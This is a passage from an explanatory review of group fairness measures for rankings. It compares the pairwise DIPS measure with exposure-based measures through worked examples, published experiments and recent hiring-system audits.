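The third row is one minus cross-group pairwise accuracy, the measure Beutel and colleagues use, and it makes group A look much worse off. Fabris and colleagues call this misleading, because the groups appear in the order A B A A in both the correct list and the system's list. They prefer the measure in the last row, which follows the rank equality error.

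The third row is still the right one for someone who wants to protect deserving items, and A's only deserving item did lose. The figure of 1 is very unreliable because its denominator is a single pair, but that is a problem with the amount of data, not the definition.

### How DIPS works

The measure that Fabris and colleagues built to close these gaps is called DIPS, for Dissatisfaction Induced by Pairwise Swaps. It takes every item i in group A and every item j in group B that is above i in the list, and gives the pair a value d(i,j):

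- 1 if i is more relevant than j
- c if they are equally relevant, where c is a number between 0 and 1
- 0 if i is less relevant than j

Fabris and colleagues recommend c = 0.5. The dissatisfaction of group A with group B is then

DIPS(A, B) = [sum over all such pairs of v(rank of j) × d(i,j)] / C

For groups of n and m items, C is the larger of n × [v(1) + ... + v(m)] and m × [v(1) + ... + v(n)]. Each is the total if one whole group were wrongly ranked above the other. The unfairness score is DIPS(A, B) − DIPS(B, A). It lies between −1 and 1, and is positive when the ranking is more unfair to group A.

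For the six applicants, C is 3 × 2.13 = 6.39. The women never have a grievance, because every man is more relevant than every woman, so the score is simply the men's dissatisfaction:

| Ranking | Wrongly ordered cross-group pairs | Men's dissatisfaction (DIPS) | Men's exposure | Women's exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M M M W W W | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| M W M W M W | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.63 | 0.47 |
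| W M W M W M | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Each alternating list half of the time | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| W W W M M M | 1 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.71 |

The sorted list gets a perfect DIPS score, as it always does when no items tie, so DIPS cannot detect the problem that led Singh and Joachims to propose exposure rules. DIPS also ignores the size of the relevance gap, so ranking a man below a woman who is 0.03 less relevant counts the same as ranking him below someone no employer is interested in.

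The result changes completely if the site rounds relevance to one decimal place, because all six applicants then tie at 0.8. With c = 0.5, the women's dissatisfaction with the sorted list is 0.5 and the men's is 0. The exposure loss that Diaz and colleagues use is just as sensitive to rounding.

DIPS also fails the test that Fabris and colleagues apply to pairwise accuracy. In the example with A1, B, A2 and A3, C is 3. A1 is wrongly ranked below an item at rank 2, and B below an item at rank 1, so with logarithmic weights DIPS is 0.21 for group A and 0.33 for group B. B therefore appears worse off, even though the sequence of groups is the same as in the correct list. Fabris and colleagues avoid this in their example by giving every rank the same weight.

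### The formula that connects DIPS to exposure

Suppose users read from the top and stop at some rank. Let s(k) be the share who stop at rank k. A user sees rank k only by stopping there or further down, so

v(k) = s(k) + s(k+1) + ... + s(N)

Fabris and colleagues use this to write an item's dissatisfaction and its missing exposure as sums over the same stopping points:

dissatisfaction of i = sum over k of s(k) × (number of less relevant items above i in the top k)

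missing exposure of i = sum over k of s(k) × [c(i) × k − T(i,k)]

Here c(i) is the item's share of the total relevance, and T(i,k) is 1 if the item is in the top k and 0 otherwise. The second formula uses the target from equity of attention, where exposure is proportional to relevance.

In the list W M W M W M, the second man is at rank 4. Half of the employers stop at rank 1 or 2 and see one woman above him who is less relevant than he is. The other half go further and see two. His dissatisfaction is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5, which equals the sum of the weights of ranks 1 and 3. His share of the relevance entitles him to an exposure of 0.56, but he gets 0.43, which is 0.13 too little.

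Less relevant items above an item push it down the list, which makes it less likely to be in the top k. The two quantities therefore usually rise together, but neither determines the other. If the site moves the third woman to rank 1 and leaves the second man at rank 2, his exposure is the same 0.63 as in the sorted list, even though the least relevant applicant is now directly above him.

### Twenty promoted items

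In their first test, Fabris and colleagues created 1,000 items, 500 in each group. Relevance was spread evenly between 0.5 and 1 in group A and between 0.2 and 0.7 in group B. They started from the sorted list and moved the 20 most relevant items of group B to a block of consecutive ranks starting anywhere from rank 1 to rank 100. The position weights fell by 10% at each rank, so almost all attention went to the first few dozen ranks.

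When the block was at the very top, DIPS was above 0.5, while the rank equality error was far below 0.1. About 310 items of group A are more relevant than a typical promoted item, which gives roughly 6,200 wrongly ordered pairs out of 250,000, or an error of 0.025. But the 20 promoted items receive 88% of the attention, and about 61% of group A is ranked below them despite being more relevant, which makes DIPS about 0.54. As the block moved down, DIPS fell steeply and the rank equality error hardly changed.

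Fabris and colleagues also calculated three measures that compare a group's share of exposure with a target share. The first target is the group's share of all items, as under demographic parity. The second is its share of total relevance, which for groups amounts to the disparate treatment constraint. The third, following Diaz and colleagues, is the share of exposure the group would get in the sorted list. Under all three measures, group A's shortfall had the same steep curve as DIPS. Fabris and colleagues conclude that giving a group more exposure than its merit warrants may cause a proportional amount of dissatisfaction in the other group.

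The two measures rise and fall together as the ranking changes, but they differ on which ranking is fair. DIPS is lowest with no promotion. The disparate treatment constraint requires some promotion, because group A has 62.5% of the total relevance but gets practically all of the attention in the sorted list. Starting the block at rank 9 gives group A 62% of the exposure and almost exactly satisfies the constraint, but DIPS is still about 0.23.

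### Ties

For the second test, Fabris and colleagues rounded each relevance to 0 or 1. This left about 500 relevant items in group A and 200 in group B. The system always put relevant items first, and whenever both groups had equally relevant items available, it chose the one from group A with a fixed probability. The researchers varied that probability from 0 to 1.

Without a penalty for ties (c = 0), DIPS and the rank equality error were both zero throughout, even when the system always favoured the same group. With a full penalty (c = 1), both varied widely. The set-up implies a DIPS score of about 1 if group B wins every tie and −0.4 if group A does.

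The version of DIPS with the tie penalty followed the same curve as the exposure measures that use relevance. Here the zeros agree as well. Nearly all of the attention goes to the top places, so almost all of the 500 relevant items in group A are below whatever group B has there, and almost all of the 200 in group B are below whatever group A has there. The two groups' grievances balance when

500 × (B's share of attention) = 200 × (A's share of attention)

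Relevant items therefore have the same average exposure in both groups, which is what the disparate impact constraint requires when relevance is yes-or-no. Group A then gets 5/7 of the attention. So when many items tie and the weights are steep, a pairwise measure that counts ties and an exposure rule based on relevance require almost the same thing.

### Women entrepreneurs

The third test used real data on founders of US start-ups who had received a first major round of investment (Series A) in the previous five years. The founders were ranked by the inflation-adjusted amount of money raised, and men outnumbered women nine to one. Fabris and colleagues used the FA\*IR algorithm to require that women make up at least half of every prefix of the ranking, down to a rank that they varied from 0 to 100.

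Women gained a great deal of exposure. They account for about a tenth of both the founders and the money, but once the rule reached rank 20, they held ten of the top twenty places, which together receive over 80% of the attention. DIPS rose quickly at first, levelled off at about rank 40, and stayed well below 0.1 throughout. The rank equality error grew faster and faster as the rule extended down the list.

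DIPS stayed low because FA\*IR promotes the best-funded women first. Each of the ten women in the top twenty had raised more money than 90% of all founders. For any one of these women, at most about one man in nine had raised more. The ten women together received about half of the attention, so the men's dissatisfaction could be at most about 0.05. If the algorithm had promoted women without regard to funding, about half of the men would have had a grievance and the score would have been around 0.25. Fabris and colleagues conclude that choosing people by merit within the promoted group keeps the other group's complaints down.

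That reassurance applies to men on average, but the loss of attention falls on the men near the top. A man who drops from rank 10 to rank 20 loses about two-thirds of the attention he had. DIPS averages these losses over all the men in the list, most of whom nobody would have seen anyway. This is another instance of the first of the four gaps, which only the item-by-item version of the measure avoids.

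The scale is also uneven when one group is much larger than the other. C depends on the worst case for whichever group could have the larger total, here the men. Even if every man were wrongly above every woman, the women's total would be only about a ninth of C, so their dissatisfaction could not exceed about 0.11, whereas the men's could reach 1. Someone using DIPS to look for discrimination against women in this list could easily mistake the worst possible result for a minor one.

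### An exposure method scored on pairwise accuracy

In an earlier experiment, from 2020, Narasimhan and colleagues compared methods rather than measures. They tested their own training methods against several others, including the 2018 method of Singh and Joachims with the disparate impact constraint, and scored each on overall pairwise accuracy (often called AUC) and on the gap between the groups' accuracies.

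The simulated dataset had 5,000 queries with 11 candidates each. One candidate per query was relevant, and each candidate had a 10% chance of belonging to the minority. Two features indicated how well a candidate matched the query, and they were less informative for the minority. The second dataset contained pairs of businesses from a large internet company, with chains and independent businesses as the groups. The third, from the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), was the search for experts described earlier. Each cell gives the accuracy, then the gap:

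| Method | Simulated | Businesses | W3C experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness rule | 0.92, 0.28 | 0.70, 0.06 | 0.53, 0.96 |
| Reweighted training data | 0.92, 0.28 | 0.70, 0.06 | 0.54, 0.90 |
| Singh and Joachims | 0.88, 0.14 | No solution | 0.37, 0.85 |
| Kallus and Zhou | 0.91, 0.12 | 0.66, 0.00 | 0.45, 0.65 |
| Beutel and colleagues | 0.84, 0.04 | 0.69, 0.05 | 0.55, 0.09 |
| Limit on the gap in training | 0.86, 0.01 | 0.68, 0.00 | 0.54, 0.10 |
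| Maximising the lowest accuracy | 0.86, 0.02 | 0.68, 0.07 | 0.54, 0.14 |

The last two rows are the methods that Narasimhan and colleagues propose. On the simulated data, exposure re-ranking halved the gap to 0.14, and a direct limit on the gap almost eliminated it, at 0.01. These two methods differ in when they make the correction as well as in their goal. Singh and Joachims adjust finished scores, and so do Kallus and Zhou, who aim directly at pairwise fairness. Kallus and Zhou's method kept more accuracy than exposure re-ranking, but its gap was barely smaller, at 0.12. The methods that reached 0.04 or less all changed the training of the model. Most of the difference between 0.14 and 0.01 may therefore come from when the correction takes place rather than from the choice between exposure and pairs.

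Some of the improvement from exposure re-ranking may also come from randomness. A random order has an accuracy of one half for every group, so the gap between groups is zero, and any method that mixes orderings moves toward that result, whatever its aim. About 31% of the simulated queries also have no minority candidate, so a rule applied to each query separately has nothing to correct in those lists.

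The W3C results are hard to interpret for any method. The model without a fairness rule used gender as a strong predictor of expertise and often ranked women above men, which explains the gap of 0.96. The Singh and Joachims figures come from the version that allows constraint violations, because the linear program had no solution for most topics. Some of the violations were large, and the result was worse than a random order on both accuracy and fairness. The best accuracy of any method was 0.55, barely better than chance. The linear program failed entirely on the business data. Narasimhan and colleagues attribute this to the very small number of pairs per query.

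More fundamentally, the experiment evaluated the exposure method against a goal it wasn't designed to meet. The disparate impact constraint equalises relevance-weighted exposure, but the table doesn't show how equal that exposure was under either the exposure method or the pairwise methods. A model with a pairwise gap of 0.01 may have given one group far more attention than the other.

### Which measure keeps its scale

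Schumacher and colleagues listed thirteen properties that a good measure should have and checked eleven measures against them by proof or simulation. The only pairwise measure they included was pairwise statistical parity, so their results don't cover pairwise accuracy.

They found an almost complete trade-off. Only the exposure measures give more weight to the top of the list, but their scale changes with the length of the list and the sizes of the groups, while pairwise statistical parity always runs from −1 to 1. These lists, all as one-sided as possible, show the effect with logarithmic weights. The exposure columns compare women with men, and the last column is the share of cross-group pairs that women win minus the share that men win:

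| List | Exposure difference | Exposure ratio | Pairwise score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 men above 3 women | −0.32 | 0.55 | −1 |
| 50 men above 50 women | −0.10 | 0.62 | −1 |
| 90 men above 10 women | −0.06 | 0.70 | −1 |
| 10 women above 90 men | 0.27 | 2.49 | 1 |

An exposure difference of −0.06 would be mild in a list of six, but it is the worst possible result for ten women in a list of a hundred. Putting those women first gives a difference more than four times as large. Schumacher and colleagues warn that this asymmetry makes discrimination against a small minority look nearly fair, and that scores from lists with different lengths or group sizes are hardly comparable. In their 2021 comparison, Kuhlman and colleagues similarly found that only the pairwise measure always reaches its maximum when one group has a total advantage.

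Exposure ratios can also mislead when they are averaged over separate lists. If one man and one woman appear in random order, the ratio of her exposure to his is 1.58 half of the time and 0.63 the other half. The average is 1.11, although a random order favours nobody. Singh and Joachims avoid this problem by dividing one group's average exposure by the other's.

Exposure measures work better than pairwise ones when the system ranks only a few members of a large population. Schumacher and colleagues consider pairwise statistical parity inapplicable in this setting. They expect a good measure to score one protected candidate at the top higher than several at the bottom in a short list, and lower in a long one. Exposure measures do this. With logarithmic weights, one candidate at rank 1 has an exposure of 1, which is more than the total for two at ranks 3 and 4 in a list of four (0.93) but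 less than the total for three at ranks 4 to 6 in a list of six (1.17).

They also tested how much exposure measures depend on the relevance scale, using Wikipedia articles that the 2021 TREC track ranked by how much editing they needed. Adding the same constant to every relevance value changed which group appeared disadvantaged for two of the five queries they plotted, under both the treatment and impact measures. Pairwise comparisons do not have this problem because adding a constant does not change the order of any pair.

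Real systems provide less evidence about whether the two families agree. *Comparing Fair Ranking Metrics* calculated several measures for book recommendations on GoodReads and academic search results from TREC. Pairwise accuracy needs the system's scores for items far beyond the displayed list, and the TREC submissions did not include those scores. For GoodReads, the researchers could sample 10,000 unrated books for each book a user had read. But they left out results for any measure that worked in only one experiment, so the paper has no pairwise figures to compare with exposure.

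The remaining measures often disagreed about which system was fairest, and pairs of measures that agreed on one dataset often disagreed on another. The GoodReads experiment compared only four algorithms, which can be ordered in 24 ways, so some of the agreement and disagreement could be due to chance. The later conference version, *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Results* (2022), adds an analysis of how sensitive the measures are to their settings.

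### Audits from 2025 and 2026

Rampisela (2025), in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, objects that researchers still often propose and use fairness measures without establishing which outputs get the best and worst scores or whether the formula can divide by zero. Terms also vary, since Rampisela's "Pairwise User unFairness" compares pairs of users, while pairwise fairness in rankings compares pairs of items.

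Recent papers often cite work on both exposure and pairwise fairness but measure neither. For example, *A fairness-aware extension of Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis for ranking* describes both but uses only measures of group representation in its experiments.

*Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (2026) lists measures of how concentrated exposure is in language models' recommendations, such as the Gini index and entropy. These can show that a few items get most of the attention, but not which group those items belong to. The Gini index of the six applicants' exposures is 0.20 for every fixed list, whether the men or the women come first, because every list uses the same six position weights. Such a measure could improve, for example, if a system shuffled the men among themselves but still ranked every man above every woman.

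Hiring systems are the closest real counterpart to the example of the six applicants. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, 2026), whose authors mostly work at the staffing company ManpowerGroup, describes an audit in which language models write the CVs. The models first produce a CV with no sign of the person's identity, then versions that each add one signal, such as gender, age or disability, and keep the qualifications fixed. Another model ranks the CVs by how closely their text matches the job description. The example audit covered five vacancies, 100 basic CVs and ten conditions, one of them neutral.

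Yashwant and colleagues calculated nine measures. Three compare the versions of a CV by score, rank and whether the candidate crosses the shortlist cut-off. Two concern the share of candidates who stay on the shortlist, and four concern how well the shortlist identifies qualified people. The nine do not include group exposure or cross-group pairwise accuracy.

Changes in score, shortlist retention and the error rates for qualified and unqualified candidates stayed within the chosen tolerances in every condition. The average change in rank and a measure of ranking quality each produced borderline results, one of them in the neutral condition. An audit based only on the shortlist would have missed these results. But the one in the neutral condition can't be evidence of bias against a group, which suggests that ordinary noise can produce borderline results.

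The average change in rank is related to pairwise comparisons, because a candidate who drops two places has two more people above them. But the audit takes the absolute value, so a rise of two places counts the same as a drop of two. It also counts a drop from rank 1 to rank 3 the same as one from 51 to 53, although the first halves the candidate's exposure and the second reduces it by about 1%.

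The audit's design would support measures of both group exposure and pairwise fairness. It records each candidate's rank and the signal added to their CV, which is enough to calculate group exposure. It also includes CVs that don't suit the job, so an auditor could compare how often a qualified candidate with a given signal ranks above an unqualified one without it with how often a qualified candidate without the signal ranks above an unqualified one who has it.
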